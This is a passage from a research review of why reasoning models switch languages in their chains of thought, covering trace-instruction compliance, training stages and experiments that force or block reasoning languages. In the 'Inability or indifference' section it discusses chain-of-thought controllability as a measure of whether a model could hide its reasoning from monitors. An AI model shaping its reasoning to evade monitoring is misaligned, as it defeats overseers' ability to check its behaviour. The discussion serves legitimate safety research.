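Some of that gain came from the retry procedure rather than from obedience. Only failed items were retried, so the score could rise but not fall, and some second attempts would have succeeded without criticism. Most of the improvement was on word limits. A model that could see its earlier working often reasoned about the conversation so far instead of solving the problem again, which made its trace shorter. Accuracy also rose, although nobody had told the models whether their answers were right. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the partly successful first attempt helped.

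Kwon and colleagues collected traces from GPT-OSS-20B and edited them to follow an instruction. A script capitalized letters, deleted commas or added the JSON wrapper, and GPT-4o translated and shortened traces. They then fine-tuned the model on 238 of these examples. Its overall compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, and its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance rose from zero to 0.35 for capitals, 0.14 for the disclaimer and 0.09 for JSON, but it fell for word limits.

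Fine-tuning on 715 more examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 and lowered accuracy to 0.68. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, because the training prompts were quite different from the test questions. Reasoning in an unnatural form may also have lowered accuracy. Training on the same traces without the edits would show how much of the drop came from the fine-tuning itself.

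The training had also covered the same types of instruction as the test. To look for a broader effect, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models on about 240 edited traces each. He then tested them on CoTControl, a separate set of instructions such as avoiding a word or repeating a given sentence. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Excluding instructions about capital letters, which appeared in both training and testing, reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 points. He argues that so little training is unlikely to teach a new skill, so the models probably had the ability already.

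In one of his transcripts, GPT-OSS-120B received a simple mathematics problem and an instruction to reason in French. It noted that it should reason in French but did not do so until it was fine-tuned. In another transcript, the fine-tuned model put "meow" between its words as instructed, but its reasoning no longer made sense, so a high compliance score does not guarantee that the model can still reason usefully in the required form.

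### Reasoning training and obedience

Kwon and colleagues suspect that models ignore instructions about the trace because RLVR puts little emphasis on the trace, but their experiments don't compare models before and after such training. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, though for instructions about the response. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 15, such as answering in Chinese or using exactly three bullet points. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.71% of the prompts.

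Fu and colleagues trained four base models in several ways. The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | All constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's traces | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a small reward for using reasoning tags | 14.52% | 24.80% |

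Every kind of training improved performance in mathematics but made the model follow instructions less often. Training on copied reasoning traces reduced instruction-following more than rewarding correct answers did, which suggests that much of the decline came from the traces. The other three base models followed the instructions on 10% of prompts or fewer before training, and in most cases that rate fell by no more than about two percentage points, or about nine of the 420 prompts. Differences that small could be due to chance.

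Fu and colleagues' explanation is that a long trace separates the instruction from the response, which may weaken the instruction's effect. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B met all constraints on 59.29% of prompts, up from 43.81%, although its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Distance can't account for most failures in the trace itself, because the trace starts right after the prompt and models such as Qwen3-32B tend to break the rule with their first word.

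The MathIF results also add a little to Long's puzzle. If rewarding correct answers tends to weaken instruction-following, or at best leaves it unchanged, then a model that reasons in Spanish when asked probably learned to do so in another part of its training.

### Inability or indifference

OpenAI now uses CoTControl to measure how well its models control their traces. The examples it gives involve keywords, lowercase letters and words added to sentences, so the results are more relevant to format than to language. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that, in traces of around 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instructions 0.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3%. It compares traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at controlling its traces.

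OpenAI regards low scores as good news. If a model can't shape its reasoning when a user asks, it may also be unable to hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his blog post *GPT 5.5* that this holds only if the model can't comply. It might instead not care what users want from its reasoning, and he sees no reason why it should.

There is some evidence that models can be indifferent to such instructions. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 often debated at length whether it had to obey a user's constraints on its reasoning trace, whereas Sol usually just followed the constraint or failed with little comment. GPT-OSS-120B fits neither description well, since it accepted an instruction to reason in French and then continued in English. The experiments with "Okay" suggest that cases like this have a more mechanical cause, with the instruction shifting the probabilities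 in the right direction but too little to displace a fixed opening.

So instructions do affect the trace, but weakly in most models and much more strongly for some requests than for others. Training on responses would produce this pattern if its effects partly spilled over to the trace. Full spillover would not have left a 42-point gap between traces and responses. The pattern would also appear with no spillover at all if models were continuing text in keeping with their prompts, as every language model does. The benchmarks can't separate these explanations because they compare finished models whose makers trained traces and responses together.

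## Counts of unprompted language switching

Researchers measure how often models switch languages unprompted by giving them ordinary questions and counting the switches in what they write. Benchmarks such as ReasonIF instead test what models do when a prompt names a language.

### How to count a switch

Li and colleagues counted switches between Chinese and English. Their program first deletes text that looks the same in both languages, such as formulas, digits, brackets and Greek letters. It labels the remaining stretches as Chinese if they consist of Chinese characters and as English if they consist of unaccented Latin letters. Because many Latin letters in mathematical writing aren't part of English words, the program also skips function names like "sin", single letters, and groups of two or three capitals, such as "AB" for a line. Each point where Chinese meets English counts as one switch,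 so a single English word inside a Chinese sentence counts as two switches.

The program can't detect a switch between Spanish and English, because it labels both as English. It also ignores Persian, one of the languages o1 users complained about. A model that answers a Chinese question entirely in English never switches within its text, so Li and colleagues also measured the share of tokens outside the prompt's language.

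Software that identifies languages from their vocabulary can tell Spanish from English, but it makes mistakes on short passages. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, left languages with Latin scripts out of their count because the software mistook the German word "also" ("therefore") for English. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, labelled whole lines, which are easier to identify than single words, but this risks missing a foreign word in the middle of a line. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, labelled single words and got 93.3% of them right in a check. At that rate, errors could outnumber the real foreign words in many traces, so it helps that they first had another model pick out the traces that mix languages.

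The amount of foreign text and the frequency of switching are separate quantities, and Lin and Jurgens measure both. The code-mixing index is the share of words outside the dominant language, and the integration index is the share of word boundaries at which the language changes. In a passage of 90 Chinese words and 10 English ones, the code-mixing index is 0.10 however the words are arranged. The integration index is about 0.02 (2 changes at 99 boundaries) if the English words stand together in the middle, and about 0.20 (20 changes) if each stands alone between Chinese words.

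### Mixing at each stage of training

Li and colleagues ran ten models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high-school and early university level, in both English and Chinese. The results for Chinese prompts were:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
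| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
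| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on R1 traces | 23.6% | 2.46 | 0.31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1 traces | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% |

On English prompts, DeepSeek-V3-Base mixed languages in 4.2% of problems. QwQ-32B-Preview did so in 0.6% (three of 500), and no other model had a higher rate than that. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview correctly converted an invented currency in English, then used a few words of Chinese to introduce the result it had already reached. These models nearly always switched from Chinese to English, whereas the screenshots from o1 showed English reasoning turning into Chinese.

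Li and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to successive stages of training. In their account, a base model mixes languages a little because its pretraining text does. Fine-tuning and human feedback then suppress the mixing, since people write and prefer answers in one language, and it returns under RLVR, which doesn't penalise it. Length accounts for only part of the rise. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote about 1,580 tokens per Chinese problem, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote only 672 even when prompted for long reasoning, but QwQ-32B-Preview also switched about nine times as often per token.

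The later QwQ-32B mixed languages in far fewer problems than the preview version. Li and colleagues suspect that its developer, Alibaba, added some constraint on language. In the problems where it did mix languages, QwQ-32B averaged about 21 switches per problem, compared with 9 for the preview.

The two distilled models fit the sequence less well. DeepSeek made them without reinforcement learning, yet they mixed languages more than twice as often as the ordinary chat models. A model can acquire the mixing by imitating traces, whatever first caused it. The QwQ models also went through training stages other than RLVR, so Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary.

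### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero anomaly

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of Chinese problems and R1 in 27.1%, and that neither did so in any English problem. R1-Zero would be expected to mix languages more than R1, because it had no fine-tuning and no reward for keeping to one language, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents R1 as the remedy for R1-Zero's language mixing.

DeepSeek gives no comparable figure. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points out that DeepSeek worked almost entirely with English prompts and did not quantify how far or in which direction the language drifted.

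Li and colleagues suggest that their greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the most probable next token. If an English word has a 30% chance at some point in a Chinese sentence and a Chinese word has 70%, ordinary sampling picks English about three times in ten, while greedy decoding never does. This could explain why R1-Zero mixed so little, but R1 was also decoded greedily. The explanation works only if English was usually the second most probable option for R1-Zero and often the most probable for R1. Rerunning both models with ordinary sampling would test this. Wang and colleagues did use sampling and found that R1 still mixed languages, but they lacked the resources to test R1-Zero.

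Which model mixes languages more also depends on the measure. R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens outside Chinese, more than twice R1's share. But in the problems where they mixed languages, R1-Zero switched twice on average and R1 sixteen times. This suggests that R1 inserted many stray words, while R1-Zero occasionally wrote a long passage in English. Alternatively, R1-Zero may have answered a few problems entirely in English, since four such answers of typical length could account for the 0.82%. DeepSeek's developers may have been complaining about these long stretches of English, which bother a reader more than an occasional English term.

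The anomaly weakens the case that RLVR causes mixing. R1-Zero is the only model in the table trained with RLVR alone after pretraining. It mixed languages in only about a dozen more problems than DeepSeek-V3, which Li and colleagues used as the comparison model without this kind of RLVR, and it switched about half as often per token. R1-Zero's starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, mixed languages in 32.2% of problems, which would mean that reinforcement learning reduced mixing. Li and colleagues set that figure aside because the base model rambled and often failed to stop.

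### Checkpoints from one training run

Measuring a single training run at intervals avoids comparing models with different histories. Li and colleagues did this with saved versions of Tina-Open-RS1, a run in which other researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model with GRPO. This algorithm, which DeepSeek also used for R1, compares each output's score with the average for the same question. Li and colleagues gave each version English problems from MATH500 and compared responses that mixed languages with responses that didn't.

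| Training step | Responses that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.63% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.81% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.44% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1200 | 85.94% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1800 | 100.00% | 0.688 | none |
| 2400 | 100.00% | 0.688 | none |

According to Li and colleagues, responses that mixed languages consistently scored higher, so GRPO made them more common. This is the most direct evidence in their paper that rewarding answers can spread language mixing. But at step 1200 single-language responses scored higher, and mixing still rose to 100% afterwards. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a sample of only 64 responses per version. If so, the average score for single-language responses at step 1200 comes from nine responses.

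Before the run began, a quarter of this small model's responses to English problems already mixed languages, whereas the two larger distilled models never mixed languages on English prompts. Model size or the method of choosing tokens might account for the difference, but Li and colleagues don't explain it.

Other training runs have shown the opposite trend. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a run in which a model free to choose its language used 47.18% English and 42.17% Chinese during the first pass through the training data. English rose to 82.70% in the second pass and stayed dominant. *Cross-lingual Collapse* likewise reports that reasoning under GRPO reverts to the language that dominated pretraining.

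Reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces mix languages more or less. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that RLVR puts no pressure on the chain-of-thought, so its language can drift. Undirected drift doesn't explain well why some runs end up in the main language of pretraining. A habit inherited from pretraining explains this better, and greater accuracy in that language may also contribute.

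### Four patterns of switching

Reading the outputs of QwQ-32B-Preview, Li and colleagues found four main patterns:

- The model uses a word or phrase from the other language for precision or brevity. In a Chinese sentence meaning "when x = 0, the division becomes undefined", only "undefined" was in English.
- It uses an English technical term. In "I remember there's a Pythagorean identity", the last two words were in English and the rest in Chinese.
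- It uses a stock phrase for checking or announcing an answer. One sentence opened with "wait a minute" in English and continued in Chinese with "I need to double-check this conclusion".
- It changes language completely when it is stuck. After writing in Chinese that the question might contain an error, the model continued in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4".

Short phrases of the first kind were the most common. Li and colleagues argue that "undefined" is more exact than its Chinese equivalents, one of which can also mean "meaningless" and another "not yet defined". They also argue that it takes one token instead of two, but saving one token in a trace of 1,500 is unlikely to change the answer. Habit could also explain the word choice if "undefined" appeared often in the mathematical text the model was trained on.

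Habit explains the stock phrases even better, and Li and colleagues think these phrases may come from fine-tuning data. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes ended a Chinese solution with the English heading "Final Answer", and that heading alone makes a problem count as mixed. The 77.4% therefore includes problems with very different amounts of English, but the heading can't account for all the mixing, because there were seven switches per problem on average.

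The complete change of language looks the most like a strategy. Li and colleagues suggest that it may help the model "clear its mind" or find cues in the other language. They also note that it tends to occur on harder problems, which the model often still fails to solve.

### Quote-and-think

Some language mixing comes from the question itself. Yong and colleagues studied s1, a family of models made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English examples from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. The original Qwen models answered school mathematics problems in the language of the question, even when the prompt included worked examples in English. The s1 models reasoned mainly in English. For questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in their reasoning traces were entirely in English.

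Most of the remaining sentences followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and then works out its meaning in English. In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white, and the model has to find the total. The model quoted the Japanese for "half that amount" and reasoned in English that "that" referred to the blue fibre. It then made up a slightly different Japanese phrase and noted that this would have changed the answer. Yong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was interpreting the Japanese grammar, since a word-for-word translation would not involve inventing an alternative.

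The model evidently learned this habit from its training data. In 68.3% of the 1,000 training examples, all in English, the trace quotes something and then reasons about it, and at least half of those quotations come directly from the question. The model did the same with Japanese questions, quoting them in Japanese.

Even when the largest s1 model mixed languages without quotation marks, the foreign words came from the question in at least 70% of the sentences Yong and colleagues examined. Russian was a partial exception, with more whole Russian sentences between English ones. Lin and Jurgens later found the same use of quotation and translation in a larger collection of about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with questions in 18 languages.

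### Language, difficulty and subject

Wang and colleagues measured mixing as entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the languages, where *p* is the share of lines in each language. Entropy is zero when every line is in one language and, using natural logarithms, 0.69 when two languages have equal shares. The researchers describe averaging the shares over a whole dataset before calculating entropy, so a model that reasons wholly in French half the time and wholly in English the other half would score 0.69 without mixing languages in any single trace. A low score shows only that a model is consistent, since a model that reasoned in English about every Japanese question would score zero.

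With these limits in mind, models mostly kept to the language of the question when it was English or Chinese, and mixed languages more when it was Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. They usually added English, and sometimes Chinese. The responses stayed much closer to the user's language than the traces did. Lin and Jurgens similarly found that English dominated mixed traces for most languages, but Chinese often dominated for questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. These three languages are unrelated to Chinese and use different scripts, so similarity can't explain the switch to Chinese.

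Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on R1's traces increased mixing. They gave models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Average entropy was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the version DeepSeek fine-tuned on the traces. On French puzzles, it rose from 0.12 to 0.43. The same fine-tuning also raised the average for two Qwen models, although the larger one mixed languages less on Chinese puzzles.

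Language mixing mostly increased with difficulty. Wang and colleagues made the puzzles harder by raising the number of characters from two to eight, and entropy tended to rise with it. On multiple-choice questions, the distilled 70-billion-parameter model's entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. Entropy was much higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the subject of the complaint on Google's forum, at 0.51, 0.74 and 0.84.

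Science and mathematics also produced more mixing than the humanities or social sciences, although the models were about equally accurate in both groups. Part of this difference may be measurement error, because language-identification software has trouble with lines that are mostly symbols, and advanced mathematics has many of them. The knight-and-knave puzzles contain almost no formulas, so their rise in entropy is better evidence that difficulty affects mixing.

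A model might switch languages on hard problems because its stronger language helps it most there. Or it might have seen difficult technical material mainly in English and Chinese, so that harder questions evoke those languages whether or not they help. Li and colleagues found that switching was slightly more frequent in longer responses even after adjusting for length, which fits both explanations and also fits the prompt's influence gradually fading.

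### Internal representations

A model passes each token through a series of layers before it outputs the next one. Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer to show which token is most likely at that point. When the distilled 70-billion-parameter model received Hindi puzzles, the most likely tokens in the intermediate layers were in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the intermediate layers and the written trace.

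For Arabic and Hindi puzzles in three models, the correlation across difficulty levels between a script's share in the model's layers and its share in the reasoning trace ranged from 0.72 to 0.996. Wang and colleagues conclude that language mixing reflects the model's internal preference for certain scripts. If each correlation is calculated over the seven difficulty levels, it must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and the two for Arabic in the largest model fall just short.

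A match of this kind is also partly to be expected, because the layers compute the next token, so a trace with more English should show more Latin script in the layers, whatever caused the English. The middle layers' preference for Latin script during Hindi puzzles is more informative, because it was present even where the model went on to write Hindi. This preference makes a slip into English easier to understand as a habit from pretraining. But Wang and colleagues did not trace the preference through training, and the preferred script could also be the one in which the model reasons best.

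### Mixing and correct answers

Several of these researchers later forced or forbade particular languages, which raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others. Counting alone can only relate mixing to accuracy in the traces that models happen to produce. Lin and Jurgens estimated this relation statistically, adjusting for differences between models, languages and questions. In their first collection, the frequency of switching had no significant relation to accuracy. In a second set of 80,532 responses, mostly from models that they had fine-tuned, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, and a more even balance of languages with right ones. Traces mainly in English were also more likely to reach the right answer than traces mainly in the language of the question.

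These associations don't show that switching caused the errors or that balance prevented them. A model that changes language when it is stuck will switch more often in traces that end in a wrong answer, even if switching sometimes helps it reach the right one. Adjusting for a question's general difficulty doesn't remove this problem, because a model can get stuck in one attempt at a question and not in another.

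## Experiments that force or forbid a reasoning language

Researchers can test whether switching languages helps a model by controlling the language of its reasoning trace and comparing how often it answers the same questions correctly. This tests the effect more directly than counts do. If models mix languages because mixing helps, preventing it should lower accuracy.

### How researchers control the language

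Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can choose. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To forbid English, a program sets the scores of all English tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, but lifted the block inside brackets so that the model could still write formulas. Their program can also force a switch by letting the model write normally up to a chosen position and then allowing only tokens from the other language.

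Wang and colleagues blocked whole scripts rather than single languages, because English and French share many tokens while the Latin and Arabic scripts share none. They lifted the block at the end of the trace, so the model could write its response in any language.

A less intrusive method is to supply the first word or phrase of the trace and let the model continue. Van Deventer and colleagues found that a single Spanish token was enough to keep some models mostly in Spanish, but the model can still change language later.

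Researchers can also fine-tune a model on reasoning traces in one language. They then don't need to block other languages, but the model's accuracy depends on the quality of the traces as well as their language.

### Blocking English and blocking scripts

QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of the MATH500 problems in Chinese when its language was unrestricted. When Li and colleagues blocked English, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems (p = 0.0017). They used greedy decoding, so the block had no effect until the model was about to write an English word. The 113 or so problems where the model never switched to English should therefore have had the same results, which leaves the whole loss among the other 387, where accuracy fell by about seven points.

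The same block raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at these problems in Chinese, probably because it saw many of them in Chinese during pretraining. Without a block, it solved 87.7% of them in Chinese and 84.3% in English, a difference of four problems. It still switched to English, which they describe as a generally helpful strategy that hurts in this case. This counts against their description of language mixing as "deliberate", since the model mixed languages whether or not it helped. It would do the same if mixing were a habit that had helped on average in training.

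Wang and colleagues found much larger gains from restricting the trace. They tested three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces, using their knight-and-knave puzzles. The table shows the average share of puzzles solved:

| Language of the puzzle | No block | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only | Own script, Latin and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
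| Hindi | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Japanese | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

These results contradict Li and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. In the condition closest to theirs, a Chinese puzzle with only Chinese characters allowed, accuracy hardly changed (0.66 to 0.65). The large gains came on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles when the models had to use Latin script, which in practice probably meant English. The language of the prompt and the language left available explain why the restrictions had opposite effects. Li and colleagues lowered accuracy by removing a language in which their model reasons well, while Wang and colleagues raised it by removing languages in which their models reason badly.

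They don't explain why blocking English cost 5.6 points in one experiment and about one point in the other. The model probably matters. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in over three quarters of Chinese problems, while the fine-tuned models did so in fewer than a quarter, so the block interfered with QwQ far more often. The task may matter too, because a puzzle about liars needs few technical terms. Li and colleagues mention that Xie and colleagues found mixing harmful in a smaller experiment, also on logic puzzles. Running QwQ-32B-Preview on the Chinese puzzles would separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

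### Side effects of the block

Li and colleagues concede that a hard constraint may by itself lower accuracy. If the model is about to write "undefined" and the program blocks it, the next most probable token may not be a Chinese word for "undefined". The model then has to continue from a sentence it would not have written. But the same block raised accuracy on the Gaokao, so the harm from this disruption doesn't always outweigh the block's benefits.

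The p-value allows a rough estimate of how many outcomes the block changed. If Li and colleagues ran a two-sided test on 500 pairs of right-or-wrong outcomes, a loss of 5.6 points with p = 0.0017 implies that about 80 problems switched between right and wrong. The model would have failed about 54 problems it had previously solved and solved about 26 it had previously missed, so many of the changes would cancel out, leaving a net loss of 28.

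The last column of the table points to a similar problem in the other experiment. On Arabic puzzles, the two larger models wrote in Arabic, Persian, English, Spanish and Chinese. These languages use only Arabic script, Latin script and Chinese characters, so blocking every other script should change very little. But it raised accuracy from 0.31 to 0.44 on Arabic puzzles and from 0.35 to 0.48 on Hindi ones. Stray characters from other scripts may have disrupted some traces when nothing was blocked, or the block may have unintentionally changed how the models wrote. Compared with this condition, allowing only Latin script raised accuracy by 0.01 for Arabic, 0.11 for Hindi and 0.18 for Japanese.

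The 32-billion-parameter model solved 35% of Arabic puzzles with no scripts blocked, 49% when Wang and colleagues limited it to Latin script, and 81% when they limited it to Arabic script and Chinese characters. This result is especially hard to explain by a preference for English.

The score of 0.05 for Hindi puzzles in Hindi script is suspiciously low. A puzzle with two characters has four possible solutions, and one with eight has 256. If the set contains equally many puzzles of each size, random guessing would solve about 7%. Many of these traces probably broke down before reaching a usable answer, since poor reasoning in Hindi should do no worse than guessing.

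A better control would disturb the trace without changing its language. Whenever the model was about to write an English word, a program could block that word but allow other English words. If accuracy fell as much as it did when all English was blocked, the loss would have little to do with language.

### Choosing when to switch

If some switches help and others hurt, a model might do better with guidance about when to switch. Li and colleagues tested about 12,000 positions in MATH500 traces by changing what happened at one position and letting the model finish. Where the model had switched language, they blocked that switch. They also forced switches at positions where both languages were likely. They identified these with a measure of uncertainty:

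*H* = (*p*_en + *p*_zh) × (−*q*_en log₂ *q*_en − *q*_zh log₂ *q*_zh)

Here *p*_en and *p*_zh are the probabilities that the next token is English or Chinese, and *q*_en and *q*_zh are those probabilities rescaled to add to 1. If each language has a probability of 0.45, *H* is 0.9. If each has a probability of 0.05 because the next token will almost certainly be a symbol, *H* is 0.1.

Li and colleagues called a switch beneficial if the model reached the right answer only with the switch, and harmful if it did so only without it. About 80% of the switches were neutral, 10.5% beneficial and 9.2% harmful. On Gaokao Cloze, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful.

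Chance would produce this near balance between benefit and harm. Changing a single token can change the rest of a trace, whatever language the token is in. Replacing one Chinese word with a Chinese synonym at the same positions would show how often the answer changes even when the language stays the same.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that predicts from the model's internal activations at one position whether a language switch there would be beneficial, neutral or harmful. During generation, they used its predictions to block harmful switches and force beneficial ones. Averaged over five random train-test splits, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze (standard deviation 2.12).

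The gain of 2.92 points amounts to only about one more correct answer per test set, since each set holds a fifth of the 118 Gaokao problems, or about 24. Li and colleagues also scored the probe directly, adding a point for each harmful or beneficial switch it handled correctly and subtracting one for each it got backwards. On Gaokao Cloze, the average score per position was indistinguishable from zero (0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040). A probe trained on the Gaokao problems also gained 3.33 points on the 2024 AIME, which is one more correct answer out of 30.

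Some of the changes seem unlikely to have affected the mathematics. In one Chinese trace, the program followed the probe's prediction and replaced the Chinese word for "elegant" with the English one, in a sentence about looking for a more elegant approach. Li and colleagues suggest that calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. Even if it does, it is hard to see how changing the word would help the model find the answer, an angle of 46 degrees. A switch to English is more likely to help in their example of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, since the English name may be more closely connected to what the model learned about the theorem.

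### Reasoning in the user's language

Instead of blocking tokens, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, opened each trace with a typical first word, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" ("first") for Spanish. They translated MATH500 into seven languages and compared an English opening with one in the language of the problem. The smallest and the most accurate of their four models gave very different results:

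| Language of the problem | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, English opening | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, opening in the problem's language | QwQ-32B, English opening | QwQ-32B, opening in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.8% | 73.6% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| Spanish | 80.2% | 46.8% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| Russian | 78.4% | 59.4% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Japanese | 74.6% | 32.6% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| Korean | 69.8% | 41.6% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
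| Telugu | 42.2% | 16.8% | 84.4% | 65.2% |
| Swahili | 37.0% | 3.8% | 67.8% | 55.6% |

QwQ-32B lost little by reasoning in any of these languages except Telugu and Swahili, and it did slightly better in Spanish than in English. The smaller model lost 33 points in Spanish, although Spanish text is plentiful online.

The models' natural openings did not consistently favor the language in which they were more accurate. On Spanish problems, QwQ-32B opened with "Okay" 489 times and "Primero" three times, although English did not make it more accurate. The smaller model opened with "Okay" 248 times and "Primero" 224 times, although English raised its accuracy by 33 points. If accuracy had shaped the preference for English, that preference should have been much stronger in the smaller model. The smaller model had no reinforcement learning, so rewards for correct answers could not have taught it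 which language worked better. QwQ-32B did have such training, but its nearly fixed use of English on Spanish problems looks like habit.

Part of the smaller model's loss may come from a change in how it reasons. When Tam and colleagues gave it English problems and opened the trace in English, its traces averaged 7.27 steps that checked earlier work. The average was 0.34 with a Spanish opening and 8.45 with a Chinese one. Tam and colleagues suggest that each language activates culturally embedded ways of solving problems. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to check its work from traces written mostly in English and Chinese, and didn't carry this over to Spanish. The Spanish opening, "Primero", also sounds like the start of a short worked solution, whereas the English opening, "Okay", is the usual start of a long trace.

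An opening word doesn't always produce the intended language. When Tam and colleagues gave the smaller model English problems and opened the trace with a Japanese word, it reasoned in Chinese about 75% of the time. They also compared opening words with token blocking and reported no significant difference in performance. But on Japanese problems, the model solved 32.6% with a Japanese opening and 42.0% when they blocked tokens outside Japanese, a gap unlikely to be due to chance with 500 problems. The choice of method can therefore change how much reasoning in a given language appears to hurt performance.

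Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated two reasons a model might fail on a question in a language other than English. It may misunderstand the question, or understand it but reason badly in that language. They compared three setups: English questions with English reasoning, translated questions with English reasoning, and translated questions with reasoning in the language of the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) adds a third possibility, that the model fails when it writes the response.

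Barua and colleagues looked for failures in understanding a language and in reasoning in it, and found both in Swahili. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on English traces and tested it on MATH500. It solved 90.2% of the English problems, but only 50.4% of the Swahili versions when it reasoned in English and 0.2% when it reasoned in Swahili. The model understood the French versions well, scoring 89.6% with English reasoning, but it scored only 67.2% with French reasoning.

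On harder problems, reasoning in the user's language lowered accuracy even for larger models. Barua and colleagues used 60 AIME problems in nine languages besides English, with five attempts at each. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned model scored an average of 28.8 points lower when it reasoned in the language of the question instead of English. In every language, it was then no more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model working in English. Barua and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if too much of the output was in another language, but this explains little of the loss, because at least 95% of this model's outputs were in the required language.

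Some failures were the kind of breakdown that a token block might also cause. The 32-billion-parameter model's traces in Telugu averaged about 31,100 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many must have reached it. In a sample of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, problems such as endless repetition made up 11.3% of errors when it reasoned in the user's language and 0.7% when it reasoned in English.

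On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the 32-billion-parameter model did better on Chinese and French questions when it reasoned in the language of the question than when it reasoned in English. Barua and colleagues attribute this to shorter reasoning, since the model's traces were two to four times longer on AIME. That may be right, but the two tests also differ in subject. The result may also depend on the model, since Tam and colleagues found that English reasoning was more accurate on a related test, by an average of 2.9 points for Chinese questions and 5.1 for Spanish ones.

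### Training on traces in one language or two

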